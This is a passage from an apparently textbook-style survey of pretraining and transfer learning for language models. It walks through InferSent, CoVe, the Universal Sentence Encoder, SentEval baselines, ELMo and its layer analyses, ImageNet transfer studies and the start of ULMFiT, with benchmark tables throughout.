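The last two parts are the absolute difference and the product, both computed entry by entry. If an entry is 0.9 in u and 0.8 in v, the difference is 0.1 and the product is 0.72. If the entry in v is −0.8 instead, the difference is 1.7 and the product is −0.72. These parts give the classifier a direct comparison of the two sentences on every dimension. After training, only the encoder is kept.

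The team compared seven encoder architectures. The best was a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each dimension over all the words:

uⱼ = maxₜ hₜⱼ

The LSTM with max pooling scored 84.5% on SNLI and averaged 85.2% on the development sets of the target tasks. Among the other encoders, SNLI accuracy was a poor guide to performance on the target tasks. The same LSTM with averaging instead of max pooling did worst on SNLI, with 78.2%, but came second on the target tasks, with 83.1%. A version that used attention to weight the words scored 82.5% on SNLI but only 82.1% on the target tasks. Conneau and colleagues suspect that attention let the network focus on the parts of a sentence that matter for SNLI and neglect the rest.

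InferSent took less than a day to train on one graphics processor. After the team added the 433,000 pairs of MultiNLI to the training data, it scored 81.1% on film reviews and 86.3% on customer reviews, against 79.4% and 83.1% for the improved Skip-Thought. Skip-Thought was still better at separating subjective from objective sentences, with 93.7% against 92.4%.

To see how much the choice of task mattered, Conneau and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences and phrases with sentiment labels. The SST encoder scored 86.0% on classifying questions by type and 83.1% on SICK's entailment labels, compared with 88.7% and 86.3% for the SNLI encoder. These results favour inference as a source task, but SNLI is also about eight times as large as SST and, like SICK, consists mostly of captions.

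The paper also lists much lower scores for encoders that another group had trained on other supervised tasks, including 64.7% on film reviews for an English-to-French translation encoder. That comparison is less informative because the other group's encoders used older and poorer word vectors, which explains part of the gap, as Wieting and Kiela (2019) point out in *No Training Required*.

### CoVe

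Translation worked better as a source task when the encoder did not have to compress each sentence into one vector. In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) chose translation because a translator has to preserve the content of a sentence, and because translated text is more plentiful than labelled data for most other tasks. They trained a network to translate English into German. The encoder, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, read the GloVe vectors of the English words, and the decoder generated the German while attending to the encoder's output for every English word.

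The team then discarded the half that generates German and froze the rest. For each English word, the LSTM outputs a vector of 600 numbers that depends on the whole sentence, which they called a context vector, or CoVe. A network for a target task receives both vectors for each word w:

[GloVe(w); CoVe(w)]

The target network still has to learn from its own labels how to combine these vectors, and in McCann and colleagues' experiments it was a fairly large network with its own LSTMs and attention. But it can use the vectors for individual words, which a SQuAD system needs to find where an answer begins and ends.

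McCann and colleagues trained one translation encoder on 30,000 pairs of image captions, a second on 210,000 pairs from TED talks, and a third on about 7 million pairs from the web, news and European Union documents. The table gives validation accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD.

| Target task | GloVe alone | With CoVe, 30,000 pairs | With CoVe, 210,000 pairs | With CoVe, 7 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
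| SST, two classes | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| IMDb | 91.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Type of question, six classes | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| SNLI | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| SQuAD | 76.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.5 |

The largest translation set gave the best result on all five tasks, but it also had the most varied language, so the amount of data may not be the only reason. The gain was 3.5 points on SQuAD and only 0.2 on SNLI, which has over half a million labelled examples of its own. Adding vectors for short strings of characters, which takes much less computation, raised SQuAD F1 to 78.1, so some of the gain there did not require translation.

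In the same setup, adding Skip-Thought vectors to the GloVe and character vectors lowered accuracy on all five classification tasks tested. On two-class SST, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.7%, while adding CoVe instead raised it to 91.2%. McCann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the size of Skip-Thought's vectors, which made training less stable.

### The Universal Sentence Encoder

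In *Universal Sentence Encoder*, Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained on several tasks at once: a version of the Skip-Thought task, matching conversational messages with their replies, and classifying SNLI pairs. The unlabelled text came from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. They report that adding SNLI improved transfer, but they give no scores for each task on its own, so their results do not show how much each one contributed.

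"Universal Sentence Encoder" accompanied the release of two encoders, each of which turns a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. One is a transformer that adds up its contextual word vectors and divides the sum by the square root of the sentence length. The other averages static vectors for words and word pairs and passes the average through a feed-forward network. The averaging encoder's computing time grows in proportion to sentence length, while the transformer's grows with the square of the length.

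Cer and colleagues trained classifiers on different amounts of SST to measure the reduction in labels needed. The convolutional networks in the table are the kind Kim used.

| System | 1,000 labels | 8,000 labels | 67,349 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 68.0 | 79.1 | 84.9 |
| Convolutional network, word2vec vectors | 68.1 | 78.9 | 83.7 |
| Averaging sentence encoder | 77.5 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
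| Transformer sentence encoder | 84.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 |

With 1,000 labels, the transformer encoder matched a network trained from scratch on all 67,349. When both used all the labels, the encoder was only half a point better. The averaging encoder was far ahead of the convolutional networks with 1,000 labels, but it hardly improved with more and was well behind them with the full set.

The comparison with word vectors is less reliable, because the word-vector baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. Word2vec gave almost no benefit in Cer and colleagues' experiments. On Kim's two-class film reviews, it lowered their convolutional network's accuracy from 76.4% to 75.1%, whereas frozen word2vec vectors had raised accuracy by about five points in Kim's own experiment.

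### SentEval and weighted averages of word vectors

Differences like this one made results from separate papers hard to compare. Each group chose its own data preparation and classifier, and on datasets of a few thousand sentences such choices can change the ranking. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) introduced a toolkit that standardizes them. A researcher supplies a function that turns sentences into vectors, and SentEval trains a standard classifier on the vectors, usually logistic regression, with set hyperparameters. The tasks include sentiment, question type, subjectivity, entailment, paraphrase detection and matching captions to images. For tasks on sentence pairs, the classifier receives InferSent's combination of u, v, |u − v| and u * v. Other tests involve no training and compare the cosine of two sentence vectors with people's ratings of the sentences' similarity.

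SentEval also made it easy to test simple methods. A plain average of GloVe vectors scored 77.4% on film reviews, compared with 81.1% for InferSent. A system trained directly on the reviews had reached 83.1%, and such systems still beat every reusable encoder on most of the tasks.

Averaging gives *the* as much weight as *dull*. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, derived a better weighting from a simple model of how text arises. In this model, a vector c represents what a sentence is about, and a word w with frequency p(w) and vector v(w) appears with probability

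P(w | c) = α · p(w) + (1 − α) · exp(c · v(w)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities in the second term sum to 1, and is assumed to be about the same for every c. The first term allows common words to appear whatever the topic. For small c, the part of log P(w | c) that depends on c is approximately

a / (a + p(w)) · (c · v(w)), with a = (1 − α) / (αZ)

The sum of this over the words in the sentence is largest when c points in the direction of a weighted average of the word vectors, where each word has weight a / (a + p(w)). With a = 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of text gets a weight of about 0.02, and one that occurs once in 100,000 words gets 0.99. The method then subtracts from each sentence vector its component along the main direction the sentences share, which mostly reflects grammar and very common words.

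On similarity tests from 2014, the plain average of GloVe vectors had a correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings, and Arora and colleagues' weighted average had a correlation of 0.69. Skip-Thought reached 0.31, and the better of two LSTMs trained on pairs of paraphrases reached 0.60. InferSent reached 0.70, only about 0.01 above the weighted average. With a trained classifier on top, InferSent beat the weighted average by 2.4 points on SST and 1.7 on SICK entailment.

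Skip-Thought's vectors contain information about meaning, despite their score of 0.31. The similarity tests use the raw cosine, and nothing in Skip-Thought's training makes the cosine meaningful. When Kiros and colleagues fitted a linear model to the vectors, the correlation on SICK was 0.858, above the 0.80 that Conneau and colleagues report for averaged GloVe vectors with a similar model. InferSent's training uses differences and products of its vectors, which may be why its cosines are more useful.

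Arora and colleagues called their method unsupervised, but Ethayarajh (2018) objected in *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings* that choosing the parameter *a* requires some labelled similarity data. Ethayarajh instead computed *a* from word frequencies and sentence lengths. Together with other changes to the method, this improved the similarity scores by up to 44%.

### Encoders with random weights

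Wieting and Kiela went further and tested encoders that had not been trained at all. They fed GloVe vectors into three kinds of network with fixed random weights and trained only SentEval's classifier. The simplest network multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results over the sentence, ignoring word order. The second uses InferSent's architecture, a bidirectional LSTM. The third, an echo state network, is a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words gradually fades.

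These networks expand GloVe's 300 numbers to 4,096, the size of InferSent's vectors. Classes that a linear classifier cannot separate in a small space are often separable after a nonlinear expansion into a larger one, even if the expansion is random. A fair test of training therefore compares encoders with vectors of the same length. The table shows accuracy on three of the ten tasks and the average score over all ten. Two of the ten tasks are scored by a correlation multiplied by 100.

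| Encoder | Film reviews | Type of question | SICK entailment | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 77.3 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| Random projection | 77.4 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM | 77.2 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 78.1 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Skip-Thought, improved version | 79.4 | 88.4 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| InferSent, retrained | 79.7 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 84.5 |

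Compared with the best random encoder on each task, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher on average and Skip-Thought 0.4 points lower. About two thirds of InferSent's lead over averaged GloVe vectors could therefore be achieved without training the encoder. Skip-Thought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors, and Wieting and Kiela expect it would do much better with newer ones.

InferSent's scores here are lower than the published ones partly because the original model included blank positions in its max pooling. Programs add these blanks to shorter sentences so that they can process sentences in batches. When Wieting and Kiela retrained InferSent without pooling over the blanks, its accuracy on customer reviews was 83.4% instead of 86.3%, a larger difference than the average gain from training the encoder.

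The results suggest that most of these encoders' performance on SentEval came from their pretrained word vectors. The encoders may also have learned things that these tasks barely test. Wieting and Kiela also trained probes, small classifiers that test what information a vector holds. One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Guessing gives 50%, and the probe reached 49.8% on the random projection, 57.3% on InferSent, 62.9% on the echo state network and 69.4% on Skip-Thought. Skip-Thought had therefore captured more about word order than the others, yet its average on the ten tasks was lower than the echo state network's. Sentiment and question type depend largely on which words occur, so recording their order does little to improve an encoder's results on those tasks.

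### The limits of labels and of a single vector

Inference data had produced the best single-vector encoder in these comparisons, but little more of it was available. SNLI and MultiNLI together have about a million pairs, which people had to write and label. There was more translation data, and McCann and colleagues' scores were still rising at 7 million pairs, but this data depends on text that someone has already translated. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) identifies the cost of such data as the main limit on CoVe. Raw text does not have this limit, and there were already signs that pretraining on it could compete with pretraining on translation. On IMDb, McCann and colleagues' best system scored 91.8%, while the LSTM that Dai and Le had pretrained on unlabelled text in 2015 scored 92.8%.

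The single vector was a different kind of limitation, because the encoder must select what to keep from a sentence before it has any information about the question or the sentence used for comparison. This limitation shows even on SNLI, InferSent's own source task, where InferSent encodes the two sentences separately and scored 84.5%. McCann and colleagues' system, which keeps a vector for every word and uses attention to compare words across the two sentences, scored 88.1%. CoVe accounts for little of this difference, since the same system with GloVe vectors alone reached 87.7% in validation.

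Compressing a sentence into one vector can even discard information about which words it contains. Wieting and Kiela trained a probe to identify which of 1,000 words appeared in a sentence, and it was right 97.1% of the time from the random projection and 79.9% from Skip-Thought. Such a loss may not matter for sentiment, but named entity recognition needs a label for each word and SQuAD needs the exact position of an answer, so both call for a vector at every word. A single vector remains useful for searching large collections, where comparing every pair of texts word by word would be too slow. Sentence-BERT returned to InferSent's training task for this purpose in 2019.

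## ELMo and word vectors that depend on context

In "A Central Bank spokesman", *Central* is part of an organisation's name, while in "The Central African Republic" it is part of a place name. A system for named entity recognition has to tag the two differently, but *Central* has the same static word vector in both. In 2017 the usual remedy was to run a recurrent network over the static vectors, so that each word's representation depended on the words around it. The network's weights started out random and were trained only on labelled sentences.

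A neural language model computes similar representations, because it has to summarise a text to predict the next word. *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (Peters, Ammar and colleagues, 2017) added these representations to a tagger and called the system TagLM. The system used one language model that reads forwards and another that reads backwards, predicting each word from those after it. Both had learned from about 800 million words of news, some 4,000 times as much text as in the labelled datasets. The team froze the two models, joined their top-layer vectors at each word, and fed the result into the tagger between its two recurrent layers.

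Adding the language models raised the tagger's F1 from 90.87 to 91.93 for named entity recognition and from 95.00 to 96.37 for chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases. The gain depended on the extra text. With language models trained only on the labelled dataset's own sentences, F1 for named entity recognition was 90.79, slightly lower than without them. A better forward model, with a perplexity of 30.0 instead of 47.7, added about 0.3 points, and so did including the backward model. Language models trained on news also helped the tagger find technical terms in scientific papers, raising F1 from 49.93 to 54.05.

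But the frozen vectors were not enough by themselves. When Peters and colleagues removed the tagger's own recurrent layers and predicted the tags almost directly from the language models' vectors, F1 fell to 88.17, well below the ordinary tagger's score.

### How ELMo computes a vector

ELMo, short for Embeddings from Language Models, applied the same idea to a wider range of tasks and used every layer of the language model instead of only the top one. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that starts from characters. For each word, 2,048 filters respond to short strings of letters, and further layers reduce their outputs to a vector of 512 numbers. This first vector does not depend on the surrounding text, but the network can compute it for any word, including one that never occurred in pretraining.

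A two-layer LSTM then reads these vectors from left to right and predicts the next word at each position. A second two-layer LSTM reads from right to left and predicts the previous word. For a text of n words t₁ to tₙ, training maximises the sum of both models' log probabilities:

Σₖ [log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log P(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, tₙ)]

ELMo's forward and backward language models share their input and output layers but have separate LSTMs. If the lower layers combined the two directions, the upper layers could receive information about the word they had to predict.

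The team trained this network on about 30 million sentences of news and reached an average perplexity of 39.7. TagLM's larger forward model had reached 30.0, but the team halved its dimensions so that ELMo would take less computation to use. Manning says in a Stanford lecture, *More on Contextual Word Representations and Pretraining*, that training took 42 days of work by one graphics processor.

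After pretraining, the network supplies three vectors for the word at position k. The first, hₖ,₀, comes from the characters, and hₖ,₁ and hₖ,₂ come from the two LSTM layers, with the forward and backward outputs joined. ELMo combines them in a weighted sum:

ELMoₖ = γ · (s₀hₖ,₀ + s₁hₖ,₁ + s₂hₖ,₂)

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ come from a softmax. Each task model learns them from its labels, along with γ, which scales the whole vector. The scaling matters because the language model's outputs can have a very different range from the values in the task network. In a version that used only the top layer, training for semantic role labelling failed completely without γ.

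As with CoVe, the task model receives this vector joined to its usual word vector. The rest of the task model is unchanged, and the language model's weights stay frozen. For SNLI and SQuAD, the team added a second ELMo vector, with its own layer weights, after the task model's recurrent layer. This raised development-set F1 on SQuAD from 85.1 to 85.6 but lowered it on semantic role labelling from 84.7 to 84.3.

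### Results on six tasks

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to a strong existing model for each of six tasks. One task was coreference resolution, which groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The table gives accuracy for SNLI and for SST, which has five sentiment grades, and F1 for the rest.

| Task | Previous best | Baseline | Baseline with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
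| SQuAD | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| SNLI | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Coreference resolution | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Named entity recognition | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| SST, five grades | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

ELMo gave the best single-model score on every task, though not always by a convincing margin. On SNLI it beat the previous best by 0.1 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.17 between training runs. In named entity recognition it gained two points over its own baseline but only 0.29 over TagLM. The gains were much larger on SQuAD, semantic role labelling and coreference, which all require a system to relate words that may be far apart.

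SNLI probably gained least because, as with CoVe, its large labelled dataset left less for pretraining to add. When the team reduced the training sets for SNLI and semantic role labelling, ELMo's advantage grew. With 1% of the semantic role labelling data, the model with ELMo scored about as well as the baseline with 10%. The baseline also needed 486 passes through the data to reach its best development score, which the model with ELMo exceeded by the tenth pass.

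For most of these tasks, the team trained the language model for one more pass over the text of the task's training set, without the labels, before freezing it. This lowered its perplexity from 72.1 to 16.8 on SNLI and from 158.2 to 52.0 on SQuAD's questions. On the SNLI development set, accuracy was 88.1% for the baseline, 88.9% with the original language model and 89.5% with the tuned one, so tuning accounted for 0.6 of the 1.4 points gained. Tuning made almost no difference to the sentiment results, although it lowered perplexity from 131.5 to 78.6.

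*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) later provided a cleaner test. It replaced GloVe vectors with ELMo's instead of adding to them, and did not tune ELMo to the task's text. F1 rose from 81.4 to 84.6 in semantic role labelling and from 89.9 to 91.7 in named entity recognition, so most of ELMo's benefit did not depend on such tuning.

Transformers and convolutional networks can also produce useful contextual word vectors. Trained as language models on the same news text as the LSTM, both scored 84.1 in semantic role labelling, and they scored 91.1 and 91.2 respectively in named entity recognition. They were slightly less accurate than the LSTM, but their contextual layers ran three to five times as fast on single sentences.

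### What the layers contain

The nearest neighbours of GloVe's vector for *play* include *playing*, *game*, *players* and *football*, which mix parts of speech and often relate to sport. With ELMo's language model, the neighbours depend on the sentence. For "Chico Ruiz made a spectacular play on Alusik's grounder", from a baseball report, the nearest use of *play* describes another player's skill. For a sentence about an actress signing to do a Broadway play, the nearest use is in a passage about actors with good roles in a successful play.

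Peters and colleagues tested this more systematically with word-sense disambiguation. They averaged the contextual vectors for each labelled sense in a training corpus, then assigned each test word the sense with the nearest average. To test for grammatical information, they trained a linear classifier to predict parts of speech from the same vectors. They ran both tests on each LSTM layer of ELMo and of CoVe, McCann and colleagues' translation encoder.

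| Vectors | Part-of-speech accuracy | Word-sense F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe, first layer | 93.3 | 59.4 |
| CoVe, second layer | 92.8 | 64.7 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 67.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.8 | 69.0 |
| Best specialised system compared | 97.8 | 70.1 |

In both ELMo and CoVe, the first layer was better for identifying parts of speech and the second for identifying word senses, which suggests that information about grammar is easier to extract from the first layer and information about meaning from the second. The differences between ELMo's layers are small, though, at 0.5 points for parts of speech and 1.6 for word senses. Always choosing a word's first sense in WordNet, a lexical database, scores 65.9 without using context. ELMo's best layer scored only 3.1 points higher, and CoVe's best layer scored lower.

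ELMo beat CoVe at both layers, but the two models differed in training data and vector size as well as source task. ELMo was trained on about 30 million sentences, and CoVe on about 7 million translated pairs. ELMo also represents each word with 1,024 numbers per layer, compared with CoVe's 600.

Since the layers differ, a task model might benefit from its own mixture of them. The next table gives development-set scores for several ways of using the layers.

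| Task | Baseline | CoVe, average of layers | ELMo, top layer | ELMo, average of layers | ELMo, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.8 | – | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| SNLI | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.6 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

The top layer alone provided most of the gain. Including the lower layers added a few tenths of a point, and learning the weights added only 0.2 over a plain average. When ELMo was added at the input, the task models tended to give the most weight to the first LSTM layer, especially for SQuAD and coreference. The top layer is used most directly for next-word prediction, which may make it less suitable for other purposes. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites newer work consistent with this, in which intermediate layers often give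 better features than the final one.

In the follow-up paper, Peters and colleagues examined deeper networks and found a similar order. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked in the lower layers. To test coreference, they matched each pronoun to the noun with the most similar vector, and accuracy peaked at 52% to 57% near the top layer. A rule that picks the first noun that agrees with the pronoun in number scored 47%.

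The character-based input layer contained little information about meaning. In the four-layer LSTM, its vectors solved 74.2% of grammatical word analogies but only 11.5% of analogies about meaning, compared with 77.9% and 79.2% for GloVe. Unlike a static table, a deep language model can represent spelling and word endings in the input layer and meaning in the layers above.

### How far the vectors vary with context

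A vector that changes with context might in principle switch between a few fixed values, one for each dictionary sense. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this with ELMo and two transformers, BERT and GPT-2. The main measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. For a word with n occurrences and vectors h₁ to hₙ in a given layer,

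SelfSim = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

A static vector has a self-similarity of 1 because it is the same in every context. Raw self-similarity can be misleading, because in most layers even unrelated words have vectors that point in similar directions. If two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors in different contexts are less alike than those of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine of random words from each word's self-similarity.

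After this correction, self-similarity was lower in the higher layers of all three models. The vectors for words such as *the*, *of* and *to* were among the most variable, although these words have few dictionary senses. The variety of a word's contexts thus seems to affect its vectors more than its number of meanings does, and the vectors do not simply switch between senses.

The models adapted word vectors to context in different ways. In ELMo's higher layers, the vectors for words in the same sentence became more similar to one another, as if each partly reflected the shared topic. In BERT's higher layers they generally became less similar, though they remained more similar than those for random words. In GPT-2 they were hardly more similar than those for random words.

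Ethayarajh also reports that a static vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors in any layer of any model. This is hard to reconcile with the self-similarity results, because ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every context, and a static vector should reproduce that perfectly. The calculation may have subtracted each word's average vector first, in which case it measured the variation around a static vector rather than how well a static vector could represent the word. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence that word identity has almost disappeared.

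A few large dimensions can also dominate a cosine. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, but without the first dimension it is 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five such dimensions dominate the cosine in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two other transformers. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions produce 97% of the average similarity between random words. After they removed five dimensions, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar to each other than random words were in every layer. They did not test ELMo, but their result rules out the strongest reading of Ethayarajh's, that GPT-2's upper layers retain almost nothing specific to the word.

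Later studies using other measures have also found that word vectors depend more on context in deeper layers. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) divides the variance of contextual vectors into differences between words and differences between occurrences of the same word. The share due to differences between occurrences grew with depth in all six models tested. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the vector of *walk* as a verb into a part common to all uses of *walk*, a part common to all verbs, and a remainder specific to the combination. Across six transformers, the remainder grew from layer to layer, but the shared parts remained. The vectors seem to combine a stable part for each word with much that depends on how the word is used.

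### The task models that remained

ELMo supplied better inputs, but each target task kept its own architecture. The semantic role labelling system had eight LSTM layers, the SQuAD system used several kinds of attention to compare question and passage, and the coreference system scored pairs of text spans. Specialists had designed each network for its task, and all of its weights except the static word vectors started from random values.

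Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, measured how much ELMo's frozen vectors depended on task-specific networks. In named entity recognition, frozen ELMo with a task-specific LSTM and an output layer that scores whole sequences of tags reached a development F1 of 95.5. Without the task-specific LSTM, F1 fell to 91.9. When they instead fine-tuned ELMo's own weights, unfreezing the layers gradually as in ULMFiT, the output layer alone was enough to reach 95.5.

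The results of fine-tuning varied. On MultiNLI, fine-tuned ELMo scored 76.4%, below the 79.6% for frozen ELMo with a specialised network, even though the fine-tuned version also had an attention layer to compare the two sentences. Peters and colleagues initially found ELMo's LSTM difficult to fine-tune, and it needed carefully chosen learning rates.

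## ImageNet, ULMFiT and fine-tuning a whole language model

Because ELMo's language model usually stayed frozen, each task still needed its own network on top. By 2018, computer vision researchers routinely took a complete network trained to classify photographs, replaced its output layer, and trained the whole network further on their own task instead. ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning) applied this method to text classification that year, explicitly following the example of computer vision.

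### How vision researchers reused ImageNet networks

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people have labelled by content. The version used in its annual competition has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 competition with a network now called AlexNet. It has five convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image, and three fully connected layers, the last of which gives a probability for each class. A network of this size overfits badly on a few thousand images, so most vision tasks had too little data to train one.

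In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested whether such tasks could reuse the trained network instead. They froze a copy of AlexNet, took the outputs of its sixth or seventh layer as a vector for each image, and trained only a linear classifier on these vectors. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the classifier scored 86.9% with 30 training images per class. The best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, scored 84.3%, and a two-layer convolutional network trained without outside data scored 65.5%. With one training image per class, the frozen features gave 33.0%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

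The features also helped on tasks less like ImageNet's. They raised the best accuracy from 56.8% to 58.8% for distinguishing bird species, and from 38.0% to 40.9% for recognising scenes such as abbeys and diners. Donahue and colleagues also trained a classifier on product photographs from Amazon and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. It was right 52.2% of the time with the network's features and 11.1% with SURF, a standard hand-designed feature.

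In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) asked which layers of a network can be reused for a new task. The first layer of an image network nearly always learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever its task. The last layer has one output for each class in its own task, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

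To find where a network's layers change from general to task-specific, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If the new network was as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general. Copying the first one or two layers had almost no effect on accuracy, copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more.

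Part of this loss came from splitting the network rather than from changing the task. As a control, the team copied and froze the lower layers of the B network and retrained the upper layers on B again. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and retraining the upper layers alone could not restore that fit. This effect caused most of the loss at layers three to five, while specialisation for A was the main cause only at layers six and seven.

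Fine-tuning removed both problems. When the copied layers were also trained on B, the networks that started from A beat those trained only on B by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or 2.1 when at least five layers came from A. B had about 645,000 labelled images, so pretraining helped even with plentiful target data.

Similarity between the tasks still mattered for frozen layers. When one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, the drop at the top layers was about 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. Even so, features from the distant task were better than random features.

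ImageNet's success led researchers to ask what makes a good source dataset. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) pretrained AlexNet on altered versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned it to find objects in the PASCAL dataset. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

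| Pretraining data | Score on PASCAL detection |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 58.3 |
| Half the images of each class | 57.0 |
| Only classes that PASCAL lacks | 57.8 |
| 127 broad classes instead of 1,000 | 55.5 |
| Places, a dataset of scenes | 53.8 |
| None | 41.3 |

No single property of ImageNet explains its usefulness. In experiments by Huh and colleagues, halving the pretraining data lowered performance by 1.3 points, and merging fine-grained classes such as dog breeds into broader ones lowered it by 2.8, while skipping pretraining lowered it by 17. More data could even hurt. When only the last layer was fine-tuned, a network pretrained on both living things and inanimate objects classified each group less accurately than a network pretrained on that group alone. The researchers used AlexNet in all these experiments and cautioned that deeper networks might behave differently.

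Human-made labels seemed to matter for pretraining. Researchers had tried pretraining tasks that need no labels, such as restoring colour to grey images or predicting how parts of a picture fit together. Huh and colleagues wrote in 2016 that some of these tasks came close to matching pretraining on ImageNet's labels, but none had beaten it.

### Early attempts to fine-tune language networks

Reusing more than the word vectors was less successful in language at first. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM to classify the sentiment of 550,000 examples from IMDb. They then transferred it to two small tasks: classifying the two-class film reviews that Kim used, and sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a place or a number. The table shows how accuracy varied with the parts of the network transferred.

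| Transferred parts | Film reviews | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| None (word2vec vectors only) | 75.1 | 90.8 |
| Word vectors, frozen | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Word vectors and LSTM, frozen | 78.8 | 55.6 |
| Word vectors and LSTM, fine-tuned | 81.4 | 90.4 |

The LSTM helped with classifying sentiment but not with identifying question types. With its weights frozen, it had lost most of the information needed for the question task, and after fine-tuning it did no better than an LSTM that started from random weights. Transfer between tasks on sentence pairs followed the same pattern. Training on SNLI first raised accuracy on SICK, which has the same labels, from 70.9% to 76.3%, but left accuracy on paraphrase detection almost unchanged, at 68.8% compared with 69.0% without transfer.

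Mou and colleagues concluded that transfer depends more on task similarity in language than in vision. They suggested that the difference comes from the input. Low-level edge detectors suit almost any photograph, but words already carry meaning, so even the lower layers of a language network may specialise in its task.

Mou and colleagues' results are good evidence against sentiment labels and SNLI as general source tasks, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning. A network can classify sentiment without representing whether the answer to a question should be a place or a number. They said they were studying pretraining on labelled data, and they did not test a language model.

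Dai and Le had already fine-tuned a whole pretrained network in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). They pretrained an LSTM either to predict the next word or as a sequence autoencoder, which reads a text into its hidden state and is trained to reproduce the text from that state. They then used the resulting word vectors and LSTM weights as the starting point for a classifier and fine-tuned all of them.

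For IMDb, Dai and Le pretrained on the dataset's own reviews. An LSTM trained from random weights had an error rate of 13.5%, and one that started with word2vec vectors had 10.0%. Pretraining the LSTM as a language model lowered the error to 7.64%, and pretraining it as an autoencoder lowered it to 7.24%, just below the previous best of 7.42%. Pretraining also stabilized training, which otherwise broke down when they enlarged the network or passed the training signal back through more words.

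The short film reviews that Kim used were harder, and pretraining on their text alone did not help. The autoencoder had the same 20.3% error as an LSTM that started from random weights, and the language model did worse, at 21.7%. Adding IMDb's reviews to the autoencoder's training text reduced the error to 18.6%, and adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews instead of IMDb's reduced it to 16.7%. An LSTM that started with only word vectors from the same Amazon reviews had a 23.3% error, so most of the benefit came from pretraining the layers above the word vectors.

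Dai and Le's method thus worked when it had enough text similar to that of the target task. IMDb's 75,000 training reviews, two thirds of them unlabelled, were enough for that task, but results on the short reviews improved most with millions of reviews. A user with a few thousand documents on an unusual subject would have neither amount.

### The three stages of ULMFiT

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, addressed this by starting from general text. Their language model is an LSTM with three layers of 1,150 units each, 400-number word vectors and heavy dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Training has three stages:

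1. Pretrain the language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, containing 103 million words. This happens once for all tasks.
2. Continue next-word prediction on the target task's text, without its labels, so that the model adapts to the vocabulary and style of film reviews, for example.
3. Add two new layers that output class probabilities, and fine-tune the whole network on the labels.

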